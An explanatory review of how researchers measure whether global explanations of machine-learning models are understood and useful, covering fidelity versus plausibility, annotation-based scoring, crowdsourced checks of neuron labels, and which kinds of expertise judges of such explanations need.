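# Measuring how persuasive global explanations of machine-learning models are to the people who use them

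## What is a global explanation, and what does it mean to measure its persuasiveness?

A machine-learning model is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from past examples instead of from a programmer. In many models that rule consists of thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them why the model produces its outputs. Explainable AI, also known as interpretable machine learning, is the branch of research that tries to produce explanations people can follow. An explanation may be a list of rules, a tree of yes-or-no questions, a chart, a ranking or a paragraph of text. Researchers have devised many ways to generate explanations but have seldom checked whether people can use them. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found a human study of some kind in 128 of 18,254 papers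 on the subject, or 0.7%.

For example, a bank might use a model to score loan applications. The model takes in facts from the application, called features (income, existing debts, length of credit history, missed payments), and estimates the risk that the applicant will not repay. If the risk is too high, the bank refuses the loan.

### One applicant or every applicant

A local explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output for one input. If a bank's model refuses an applicant, for example, the local explanation might be that they had a short credit history and two missed payments. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all its inputs. For the bank, it could be the full set of rules that determines every applicant's score, or a ranking of the features by how much they matter over all applicants. Many local methods give each feature an attribution, a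 number for how much it contributed to one output. Averaging these attributions over all applicants produces a global ranking.

Local explanations can each be correct and still confuse the reader. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes two messages that a credit-rating agency might send to the same customer. One praises the customer for keeping credit usage low, and the other warns that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. Whether the customer should use more credit or less depends on how the score weighs these two factors against each other, which is a fact about the whole model. A global explanation can also reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023) presents a loan model as rule sets that cover all applicants.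 As the developers expected, information about the loan itself had the largest effect, but they also found a rule that counted against applicants whose details had been verified.

A loan officer wants to know why the model recommends approving or refusing a particular applicant, and how similar customers fared (*One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, 2019). Local explanations are enough for that. A global explanation is for someone deciding whether the bank should use the model at all, such as a risk manager or an auditor. Researchers have mostly studied the loan officer's situation. Almost all the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) include local explanations, because users need them to accept or reject a recommendation, but the studies disagree about the use of global ones. Of the 97 papers with user studies that *Towards Human-centered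 Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) sorted by explanation type, more than thirty used feature-based local explanations and five used global ones. Most of the evidence on how people respond to explanations is therefore about local ones, and whether it also applies to a long rule set is a separate question.

### Readable models and surrogate models

Some models are designed to be readable. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to reach a decision about each applicant, so the tree is both the model and its explanation. Chen and colleagues built a similarly readable loan model. It sorts the 23 features of a public credit dataset into groups, assigns risk points to each range of a feature's values, adds up the points within each group, and combines the group scores into one estimate of risk. An online display shows every step of the calculation.

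The bank may instead have a model that no one can read, such as a large neural network. It can then train a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one and serves as its explanation. The bank runs many applications through the network, records the scores, trains a small decision tree to reproduce them, and shows people the tree. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) calls this "mimic learning", with the complex model as teacher and the simple one as student. But users are then studying a different model from the one that scores the applicants. Wherever the tree and the network give different scores, the explanation is wrong about the network, and users can't tell from the tree where this happens.

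### Generalizability, fidelity and persuasibility

Unlike a loan forecast, an explanation can't be checked against a correct answer, or "ground truth", because users want different things from explanations. Yang and colleagues therefore proposed judging explanations by three general properties.

Generalizability is how well the knowledge in an explanation applies to new cases. To measure it for a rule list, a researcher uses the rules to predict the outcomes of loans set aside for testing and counts the errors. This gives the model's own accuracy if the model is readable by design, or the surrogate's accuracy if the rules are a surrogate.

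Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. A model that is readable by design has full fidelity because the model is its own explanation. Researchers measure a surrogate's fidelity by comparing its predictions with those of the original model.

Persuasibility, or persuasiveness, is the extent to which a given group of users, on a given task, understands an explanation, accepts it and finds it useful. Measuring it requires human participants, whereas a computer can calculate the other two properties from data.

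An explanation can score well on one property and poorly on another. A surrogate tree might predict defaults well but use a different method from the bank's network, which would give it good generalizability and poor fidelity. A list of four hundred exact rules could score well on both properties and still be too long for anyone to understand. Yang and colleagues expect developers to care most about generalizability and fidelity, and ordinary users about persuasiveness.

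The word "persuasive" has narrower meanings elsewhere, which causes confusion. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) summarises Tintarev and Masthoff's well-known list of seven goals from research on recommender systems. That list uses persuasiveness only for convincing users to consider an item, and treats it separately from trust, satisfaction and good decisions. Rong and colleagues report another usage, in which persuasive power is the capacity to make users follow a model whether or not it is right. In Yang and colleagues' sense, an explanation can be highly persuasive even when it turns a risk manager against the model, because the manager understands it, believes it, and uses it to stop the bank from relying on a bad scoring system.

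### Useful, satisfying, comprehensible

Yang and colleagues formally define persuasibility as "the usefulness degree to human users" and, in the same sentence, as the measure of "subjective satisfaction or comprehensibility". This definition is loose because it combines three properties that don't rise and fall together. An explanation is useful if it helps someone do a job better, satisfying if the person is pleased with it, and comprehensible if the person can follow it.

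In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people at what age each of a series of imaginary Americans should start drawing Social Security benefits to collect the most. After each practice case, one group read an explanation that gave a reason, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later for higher monthly payments. A second group read an empty explanation, which said only that the best age is the one that pays best, and a third read none. On a later test without help, people who had read real reasons missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had read none. The two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the program. These explanations were local, each covering a single case. An empty summary of a whole model might also satisfy readers as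 much as an informative one, but this experiment did not test that.

Usefulness and comprehensibility can also differ. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested a chatbot meant to stop users from reading more into an explanation than it supports. The explanations were local, consisting of feature attributions and curves that show how the prediction for an individual case changes as one feature varies. Users found the chatbot more useful than a version that only disclosed the explanation's scope, but their ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ significantly.

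Persuasiveness also depends on who is reading and for what purpose, so Yang and colleagues say it should be discussed only for the same users and the same task. In their example of a self-driving car, an engineer worried about safety may want a sophisticated explanation, while a driver needs one short enough to take in at the wheel. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed global and local explanations of a credit model to a small group of legal experts, who were checking a credit decision against European data-protection law. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. A data scientist looking for bugs in the same model might have found them adequate without contradicting the experts' judgment.

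Yang and colleagues also warn that developers who focus too much on satisfaction may end up with explanations that persuade users "instead of actually interpreting systems". They take this ethical concern from Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), a position paper without an experiment. Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it is as faithful to the model as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some fidelity to suit the reader. Some persuasion in this sense is hard to avoid, since even cutting a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that a person can read it counts. But people better understand and trust models that match their expectations. Suppose the bank's loan officers believe that income decides everything, while the model relies mostly on length of credit history. They may well rate an explanation with income at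 the top higher than the true one. A developer who tunes explanations to ratings will drift towards the inaccurate explanation without meaning to deceive anybody, and others will copy whatever scored best. Nobody can detect this drift from ratings alone, so somebody has to measure fidelity separately.

### What studies record

Nobody can observe persuasiveness directly. Studies record one or more of the following in its place.

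| Measure | What participants do | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Score a statement such as "I understand how the model works" | How clear, helpful or satisfying the explanation feels |
| Stated trust | Score a statement such as "I trust the system's decision" | The confidence people report |
| Agreement rate | Make decisions with the model's output in view | How often people follow the model, right or wrong |
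| Response time | Do a task with the explanation against a clock | How much effort the explanation takes to use |
| Accuracy | Answer questions or make decisions that have a correct answer | Whether people get things right with the explanation |
| Simulatability | Predict the model's output for a given input | Whether people have grasped how the model behaves |

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect and the easiest to read too much into. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) showed 128 people four local and three global explanations, including a chart of which features matter most to a credit-risk model. When a language model added a written commentary, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose by 0.26. The study did not test whether anyone's understanding had improved. It may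 not have, since a survey by Rong and colleagues found that perceived and actual understanding often differ. They cite one experiment, on local explanations, in which people lowered their ratings of their own understanding once they had to apply it.

Agreement with the model has a different weakness as a measure, because it can rise without people's decisions getting any better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict students' grades or adults' incomes after showing them an AI's prediction. In most conditions, people also saw a written local explanation. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutrally worded explanation than when they saw only the prediction. Their decisions were no more accurate, apparently because they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong.

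Yang and colleagues deny that satisfaction can be the sole standard, relying on evidence from *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). That experiment used rule sets, a common form of global explanation, although the researchers wrote the rules by hand rather than deriving them from a trained model. Satisfaction varied with response time, while accuracy showed no clear trend. This is weaker support than it looks, because participants were told to put accuracy first and speed second. As Lage and colleagues point out, that probably made any differences appear in response times instead of accuracy. The participants were also crowdworkers, recruited and paid through an online platform, so quicker tasks meant a better hourly wage.

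In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) took several measures of the same people as they used a global explanation. The 42 participants forecast hourly bike rentals using a model that is readable by design and plots of how each feature affects its predictions. The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data so that it made visible mistakes. Participants' forecasts were off by 99 rentals on average and the model's by 121. Participants correctly answered 48% of the questions about how the model behaves, where guessing would give 20%, and 33% of the questions about where it goes wrong, where guessing would give 17%. So they could forecast better than the model while missing two thirds of the questions about its errors. It is unclear how much the plots helped, because everyone had them, and common sense about weather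 and rush hours may explain a good part of their accuracy.

### Why global explanations are harder to test

Yang and colleagues single out measuring the persuasiveness of global explanations as an open problem, for two reasons. First, judging a global explanation takes broader knowledge. A loan officer can assess the reasons for one refusal from that applicant's file, but assessing the rules for all applicants requires understanding lending as a whole. If the judges lack that understanding, the results will be unconvincing or even misleading. Second, global explanations in real use contain so much information that an evaluation could take an extremely long time.

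They mention two remedies, each with a drawback. Researchers can replace the real task with a simpler proxy task. But the proxy has to keep the essence of the original, and it takes considerable work to identify that essence and build a task around it. Alternatively, researchers can shorten the explanation to a top-k display, which contains only the k highest-ranking features, rules or examples. Participants then judge something less complete than the explanation under test, and they lose the full view of the model that was the reason for having a global explanation.

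Yang and colleagues support all this by argument alone. They tested no global explanation on anyone and gave no figures for how long an evaluation takes or how inaccurate unqualified judges are. The difficulty probably varies a good deal with the task. Participants in Kruschel and colleagues' study managed tolerably well with a global explanation despite having no special expertise, but the researchers had picked bike rentals precisely because lay people can reason about temperature, wind and time of day. Even then, sessions averaged 74 minutes. Few people outside a bank could reason as easily about how to weigh a limited credit history against a low debt.

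## Can human annotations serve as an answer key for a global explanation?

The studies described so far showed explanations to people, so testing a different explanation means recruiting people again. Annotation would cost less because people mark up the inputs only once, without seeing any explanation, and a computer compares each new explanation with their marks, which serve as the answer key. According to Yang and colleagues, researchers often measure the persuasiveness of local explanations this way, in tasks where people usually agree on the right marks, such as finding the objects in a photograph.

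### Boxes and highlighted words

Suppose a model labels a photograph "dog". The local explanation might be a heatmap, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to that label. An annotator has already drawn a rectangle around the dog, known as a bounding box. The researcher keeps the pixels that score above some cut-off in the heatmap and measures how well this region (A) overlaps with the box (B). The usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

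IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The IoU is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. If the box has 6,000 pixels, the heatmap region has 5,000, and they share 4,000, then the union has 7,000 and the IoU is 4,000/7,000, or about 0.57. Identical regions score 1, and regions that share no pixels score 0.

For text, annotators highlight the words that justify the right answer, and these highlights are called rationales. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets with rationales, including film reviews labelled positive or negative and factual claims labelled true or false against a source text. Because a single extra word would rule out an exact match, *ERASER* counts a passage in the explanation as a match if its IoU with a rationale, measured in words, is above 0.5. If the annotator marked "utterly dull and far too long"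 and the explanation has "dull and far too long", the two share five of six words, so the passage counts.

Even here the answer key is imperfect. DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on six of the datasets and found Cohen's kappa values from 0.62 to 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some rationales were also incomplete, because a few negative sentences are enough to show that a review is negative, and an annotator may leave the rest unmarked. An explanation that picks out one of the unmarked sentences then loses points, even though that sentence is also evidence that the review is negative. To reduce this problem, DeYoung and colleagues paid for exhaustive markings on part of the data.

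### A global explanation has no input to mark

Each box or rationale belongs to one input. Yang and colleagues give this as the reason researchers usually apply annotation to local explanations rather than global ones. An annotator can circle the missed payments on one loan application. But the rule "refuse anyone with two missed payments and less than three years of credit history" cannot be circled on any application, because it covers every applicant, including people who have not applied yet.

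Pooling human annotations of individual cases gives an incomplete answer key for a global explanation. A bank's loan officers could circle the decisive entries on a thousand applications, and an analyst could count how often they circled each feature and compare the counts with the model's global ranking. But the counts would depend on which applications were included, and they would omit the cut-offs and combinations that make up a rule. A rule set that refuses people at two missed payments could get the same score as one that refuses them at five, if both use the same features equally often.

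The bank could instead apply the rules to each application and compare the results with the officers' decisions. This gives every rule set a score, but the score measures the rules' accuracy as a lending model, which comes under generalizability rather than persuasiveness.

The remaining option is for officers to mark the explanation itself, by going through the rules and ticking the sound ones. They would then face both difficulties that Yang and colleagues describe, the breadth of knowledge required and the length of the explanation. This option also loses the main advantage of annotation, because the ticks apply only to the rules the officers read, and a new rule set needs a new round of ticking.

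### Agreement with annotators is not fidelity

Even if someone found a way to mark up a global explanation, annotators would still mark the reasons they consider good, which may not be the ones the model used. Suppose a film-review model relies only on a rating such as "8/10" at the end of the text. If an annotator marked the praise for the acting instead, a correct explanation that highlighted "8/10" would score zero, while a false one that highlighted the praise would score well.

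Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore separate plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, their word for fidelity. They argue that a test of fidelity should not involve human judgement of explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need an explanation. They also rule out human-provided answer keys, because an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a record of good reasons for the right answer doesn't show why the model gave a wrong one. They worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with convincing reasons that played no part in the prediction.

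Data from *ERASER* show that agreement with annotators and fidelity to the model do not always go together. DeYoung and colleagues took one model per dataset and explained its predictions with several local methods. One used attention weights, numbers inside the network that control how much each word feeds into the next step of the calculation. Another, LIME, changes the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. They measured agreement with the annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect. To test fidelity, they deleted the words each method ranked highest and recorded how far the model's confidence in its prediction fell. A large fall suggests that the model had relied on those words. The table gives the results for five of the datasets.

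| Task | Agreement, attention | Agreement, LIME | Fall in confidence, attention | Fall in confidence, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.187 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.036 | 0.213 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.080 | 0.223 |
| Fact checking | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.037 | 0.212 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.105 | 0.437 |

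Attention agreed better with the annotators on the first three tasks, but deleting the words LIME selected lowered the model's confidence more on all five. Someone choosing a method by annotation alone would have picked the less faithful one on those three tasks. On the common-sense questions, the annotations were hardly informative, since ranking the words at random scored 0.594, better than LIME. The deletion test also has weaknesses because it assumes that words contribute independently, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that this assumption has attracted justified criticism.

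How much this matters depends on what the annotation score is for. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that plausibility and fidelity are useful for different purposes, and Yang and colleagues list annotation as a measure of persuasiveness, not fidelity. Agreement with human reasons is relevant to whether people will accept an explanation. But acceptance is only part of persuasiveness, and annotation measures it indirectly. The annotators never see the explanation, so their marks can't be used to tell whether anyone understood it or did a task better with it.

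DeYoung and colleagues respond to the problem by reporting agreement and fidelity side by side, without combining them into one ranking. For some models they report only agreement, because one part of the model selects passages from the text and the other predicts from those passages alone, so the prediction is certain to be based on the selected passages. One such model, which had not been trained on the annotators' rationales, scored 0.92 out of 1 at classifying film reviews, but its passages scored only 0.012 for agreement with the rationales. Counting individual words instead of whole passages raised the agreement to 0.32. So a model can perform well using evidence that annotators would mostly not have chosen. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want such a design tested, because researchers also considered attention weights faithful by design until later work cast doubt on this. Knowing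 which passages the second part received also does not explain why the first part selected them.

An explanation that helps users isn't necessarily faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted punctuation unconvincing, ignore those predictions, and make better decisions. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked.

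### One neuron, every image

Annotators can check one kind of explanation that covers all inputs. A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every input. Researchers have built programs that write a short text label, such as "pets", for a neuron in an image-recognition network. If the label is right, the neuron should have high activations on pictures of pets and low ones on everything else. The label therefore implies whether the activation should be high or low for every possible image, and a person can tell which by looking at the image.

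The label is global with respect to inputs but covers only one component of the model. Scoring it this way also avoids much of Jacovi and Goldberg's objection. The raters judge whether a picture contains a pet, not whether "pets" is a good explanation. A computer then compares their answers with the network's activations, so the score measures fidelity even though it depends on human judgement about the pictures.

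Researchers have usually shown raters only the images that activate a neuron most strongly and asked whether the label fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats the label as a prediction of when the neuron will be active and shows that this test measures only recall. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), where true positives (TP) are active images that contain the concept and false negatives (FN) are active images that don't. The formula leaves out images that contain the concept but don't activate the neuron, so a label can be far too broad and still receive a perfect score.

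The example uses six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. Precision, the third column below, is how often the neuron is active on pictures that fit the label.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision also gives "dog" and "cat" a perfect score. Only IoU, the formula used for bounding boxes, singles out "pet" as the right label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned this idea into two general checks, one for scores that favour overly narrow labels and one for scores that favour overly broad ones. In the first check, they randomly delete half of a concept's yes marks and see whether the score drops, as it should. Of the 18 scoring methods they examined,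 only five passed both checks, among them IoU and the correlation coefficient.

### What it costs to rate every image

In a follow-up study, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used crowdworkers to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the concept in its label. For n images, where aᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i and cᵢ is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, the correlation is:

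ρ = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σ(a) σ(c))

Here ā and c̄ are the averages over all images, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the values vary. The score is close to 1 if images with the concept have high activations and the others have low ones, and close to 0 if there is no relation. With activations of 1 and 0 in the six-picture example, "pet" would score 1 and "dog" 0.71. "Animal" would get no score because it fits every picture, so its values don't vary.

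The activations cost almost nothing to compute, but a person has to supply each c. At $0.004 per rating and three raters per image, checking one label for one neuron across all 50,000 test images would have cost $600. The researchers wanted to check 1,000 neuron-label pairs, which would have cost $600,000.

Most concepts are too rare to evaluate by rating a small random sample of the pictures. If one picture in a thousand shows a lizard, a random sample of 90 pictures has a 91% chance of containing none, in which case the correlation can't be estimated. Oikarinen and colleagues instead used importance sampling, which selects informative pictures more often and gives them less weight to correct for this. A picture that was 20 times as likely to be selected as in a random draw counts for one twentieth as much in the estimate. The most informative pictures are those that contribute most to the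 sum in the formula, such as pictures with a high activation that also contain the concept. To guess roughly which pictures contain the concept before they were rated, the researchers used SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. In their tests, importance sampling reached the same accuracy as random sampling with about one thirtieth of the pictures.

### Why a small error rate ruins a rare concept

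The raters also make mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how often by collecting ratings for neurons whose labels were clear categories, such as "lizard", for which the dataset already had the right answers. The crowdworkers were wrong 13% of the time.

When a concept is rare, a 13% error rate can make most yes verdicts wrong. Suppose that a concept is present in 100 of 10,000 pictures. A rater who is wrong 13% of the time correctly says yes to 87 of those 100, but also says yes to 1,287 of the other 9,900, so only about one yes in sixteen is right. Taking the majority verdict of three raters helps, because at least two have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.13² × 0.87 + 0.13³, or 4.6%. This leaves about 95 true positives and 458 false ones, so five out of six yes verdicts are still wrong.

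*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, repeated the test with twice as many neurons and found a higher error rate, about 23%. The table shows the example at both error rates. Its last column gives the correlation that a perfect label would appear to have if the neuron were active on exactly the 100 pictures with the concept and the raters' mistakes were independent.

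| Raters | True positives | False positives | Apparent correlation of a perfect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 13% error | 87 | 1,287 | 0.21 |
| Majority of three, 13% error | 95 | 458 | 0.39 |
| One, 23% error | 77 | 2,277 | 0.13 |
| Majority of three, 23% error | 87 | 1,330 | 0.21 |

At the higher error rate, three raters do no better than one rater did at the lower rate. A label whose correct score is 1 would get 0.21, and a researcher who treated the ratings as accurate would discard it.

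Majority voting also ignores how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues replaced it with Bayes' rule, which combines the ratings with a prior, an advance estimate of how likely the concept is to be present. If the prior for a picture is 1%, raters have an error rate of 13%, and two raters say yes while one says no, a majority vote records a definite yes. Bayes' rule gives a probability of only 6%, because a mistake is still much more likely than a rare concept. With a prior of 50%, the same three ratings give 87%. The researchers tried using the same low prior for every picture and using SigLIP to set a prior for each one. The SigLIP version reached the same accuracy as the alternatives with about one fifth of the ratings.

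### Which labels were best

With both techniques, Oikarinen and colleagues needed only 90 pictures and two raters for each label, which cost $0.72 per label and $720 for the whole study of 1,000 pairs. They estimated that equally accurate results would have cost $108,000 with random sampling and ordinary ways of combining ratings. *Beyond Top Activations* revised these figures along with the error rate. In the revision, importance sampling cuts the cost by a factor of about 13 and the Bayesian method by a factor of about 3, or about 40 together. The revised study used 180 pictures and three raters per label and cost $2,160, compared with about $90,000 without the two techniques.

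The study compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image-recognition networks. Linear Explanations came first in both versions. It can describe a neuron as a weighted mixture of concepts, but here it had to choose a single one. In the first version its average correlation was 0.19, against 0.16 for the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, and about 0.12 for the other three. Two of those, MAIA and DnD, use large language models to write their labels. Oikarinen and colleagues think these methods did poorly because they look only at the images with the highest activations, which makes their labels too specific. Linear Explanations was the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations.

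This ranking calls for caution. Linear Explanations used SigLIP to help choose its labels, and SigLIP also supplied the prior for the main results, so the winning method and the answer key shared a source. Without SigLIP's prior, Linear Explanations still came first on both networks, but its lead was less than twice the standard error of the scores, so chance could explain it. Two of the researchers had invented Linear Explanations, but they had also invented CLIP-Dissect and helped develop DnD.

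Even the best scores were low, at about 0.2 in the published version. Rater noise probably explains some of this, but it can't explain all of it, because Linear Explanations scored only 0.24 and 0.30 on the two networks when SigLIP did all the rating instead of crowdworkers. Either the labels are poor or many of the neurons don't correspond to any concept that a short label could name.

### From one neuron to a whole model

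One layer in the study has 2,048 neurons. Checking one label for each neuron would cost about $4,400 at $2.16 per label, compared with more than $1.2 million for rating every picture, so price is no longer the obstacle. But even a complete set of correct labels would not show how the neurons combine to produce the model's answer, which is most of what a global explanation is for.

Whether the same approach would work for other global explanations depends on their form. A rule such as "refuse anyone with two missed payments and less than three years of credit history" implies a yes or no for each applicant, just as a neuron label does for each picture. But the bank already has the payment records, so a computer can check the rule against the model's decisions without annotators. Annotators are needed only where the explanation refers to something the data do not record, such as whether a picture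 contains a lizard. A feature ranking such as "income matters most" does not imply a yes or no for any particular applicant, so an annotator could not confirm or refute it by answering a question about a single application.

For neuron labels, the crowdworkers' answers measure how well the words match the activations. But nobody in the study used a label to predict what the network would do or to decide whether to rely on it, and a label with a correlation of 1 could still be useless to its reader. Finding out whether an explanation is useful requires testing it with people.

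## Who is qualified to judge a global explanation?

Yang and colleagues ask that the people who judge a global explanation have a broad understanding of the task, but they do not say what those people need to understand. Studies commonly divide participants into experts and lay people. That division is too coarse for a global explanation, because a person can be an expert in one relevant subject and a beginner in another. For example, an experienced loan officer may never have seen a chart of feature attributions.

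### Knowing the domain, the method and the situation

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to placing everyone on one scale from novice to expert. They instead sort knowledge by subject: the data's domain, machine learning, and the "milieu", or the setting in which people use the model, from the office to the wider society. Knowledge of each subject prepares a judge for different questions about the bank's rule set.

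Someone who knows lending can say whether a rule makes sense to a lender, whether the rules leave out a well-known risk, and what might have caused an odd pattern. Someone who knows machine learning can say what the numbers on a chart measure and whether an odd rule might come from how the data was prepared. They would also know that a feature can rank low because a near-duplicate shares its importance. Someone who knows the situation in which the model is used can say what happens after it produces a score, and to whom. Suresh and colleagues consider an explanation of a loan model incomplete if it leaves out redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, or the difficulty former prisoners have in finding work. A rule that rewards long employment may seem reasonable to both a lender and a data scientist, but someone who has looked for a job after leaving prison will see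 that it shuts out former prisoners.

A person can gain such knowledge from textbooks, practice with tools or lived experience, and Suresh and colleagues treat all of these as expertise. Cruder labels hide these differences. For example, *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) reports a test of global and local explanations with two groups, "AI experts" and "non-AI experts". The second group included both clinical researchers, who could compare the rules with the medical literature, and carers, who might know much more about patients' daily lives.

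Suresh and colleagues derived their scheme from other people's work and did not test whether it improves judgements. A medical case shows why the distinctions matter.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate model was a neural network that nobody could read. A less accurate model used readable rules, one of which implied that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

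The rule described the data correctly, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a model that decides whom to admit could use the same pattern to send asthmatics home. The project's researchers were sure that the neural network had learned the pattern too. They could have corrected for asthma, but they could not tell what else the network had learned, so they decided not to use it on patients.

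In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the researchers noticed the rule before the doctors on the project did, and says that nobody needs a medical background to question it. The researchers took it to the doctors at the next meeting, and the doctors worked out why the pattern was probably real. Whether it was also dangerous depended on what the model was for. Caruana points out that an insurer could rightly use the rule to set its prices, because an insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually receive. A doctor who did not know about the plan to use the model for admissions could have explained the rule correctly without objecting to it.

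Judges may also need to know how the data was recorded. Caruana and colleagues later trained a new readable model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients. The model shows each feature's effect on risk as a graph. The heart-rate graph looked strange because it was nearly flat between 40 and 120. The data contained no rates in that range, apparently because whoever recorded them had entered every normal heart rate as zero. A heart specialist relying only on medical knowledge would not have known that the flat stretch came from a gap in the records.

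This is a case history told by people who took part in it. Nobody showed the rules to a panel of doctors and counted how many objected, so the account does not show how reliably doctors find such problems. The asthma rule was also easy to spot because it is a single line that contradicts common sense.

### Data scientists who misread the charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, counted how often data scientists noticed problems in a model's training data. They planted faults in the data, then trained models to predict which Americans earned more than $50,000 in 1994. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. This made predicted income spike at 38. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then examined a model using global and local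 explanations and a printed tutorial, and answered questions that pointed towards each problem. The researchers counted a problem as noticed if the answer contained any hint of confusion or suspicion.

| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Many high earners have the age 38 | 4 of 11 |
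| Two features contain the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours are divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employees appear under three different labels | 1 of 11 |

Despite these results, the participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said that age 38 seemed to raise income the most. This participant did not know why, but concluded that it made sense because the chart showed it.

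Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw scrambled explanations, in which the names of the most and least important features were swapped. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they rated it as no less ready for use. Very few people in either group understood the global explanation, a bar chart of feature importance. Only 1.9% could accurately describe what its score axis measured, and another 1.9% were partly right. About 48% repeated the title of the axis, and another 48% did not understand it at all.

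People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. But one participant with four years of experience saw nothing wrong with scrambled explanations, while another with two months worried about the spike in the age chart. The study had no comparison group from outside the field, so it cannot show whether data scientists judge explanations better or worse than loan officers would.

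Domain experts, by contrast, know their subject better than the explanation method. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a visual tool that shows feature attributions alongside rules extracted from a model. Participants with a background in explainable AI could relate the two fairly readily, while an expert in meteorological data found the connection less intuitive. This was only one person's difficulty, but other domain experts could plausibly share it.

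### Comparing experts with lay people

Comparing two groups is informative only if both answer the same question. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) tested global explanations of a credit model on 55 crowdworkers and 55 credit-modelling practitioners. Their method sorts applicants into groups for whom similar features matter, then ranks the features for each group.

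The crowdworkers saw a bar chart of ten features, three of which were random noise, and had to remove the three least important. They removed the noise in 94% of cases. But the researchers had hidden the feature names, so the workers only had to find the three shortest bars, which required no knowledge of credit. The result showed that people can read the chart.

The practitioners saw this kind of explanation next to one from an older method, SP-LIME, and said which would more intuitively help them to improve the model. Their answers divided almost equally between the new method, the old one and no preference. These results don't show that the explanation worked for lay people but failed with experts, because the crowdworkers took a test with correct answers instead of comparing the two methods, and the practitioners never took that test.

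*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) has a similar limitation. Its explanations were local and listed the concepts a model had recognised in a case. Dermatology specialists and trainees used them to diagnose skin diseases, while 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, used them to play blackjack. Any difference between the groups could come from the people or from the task.

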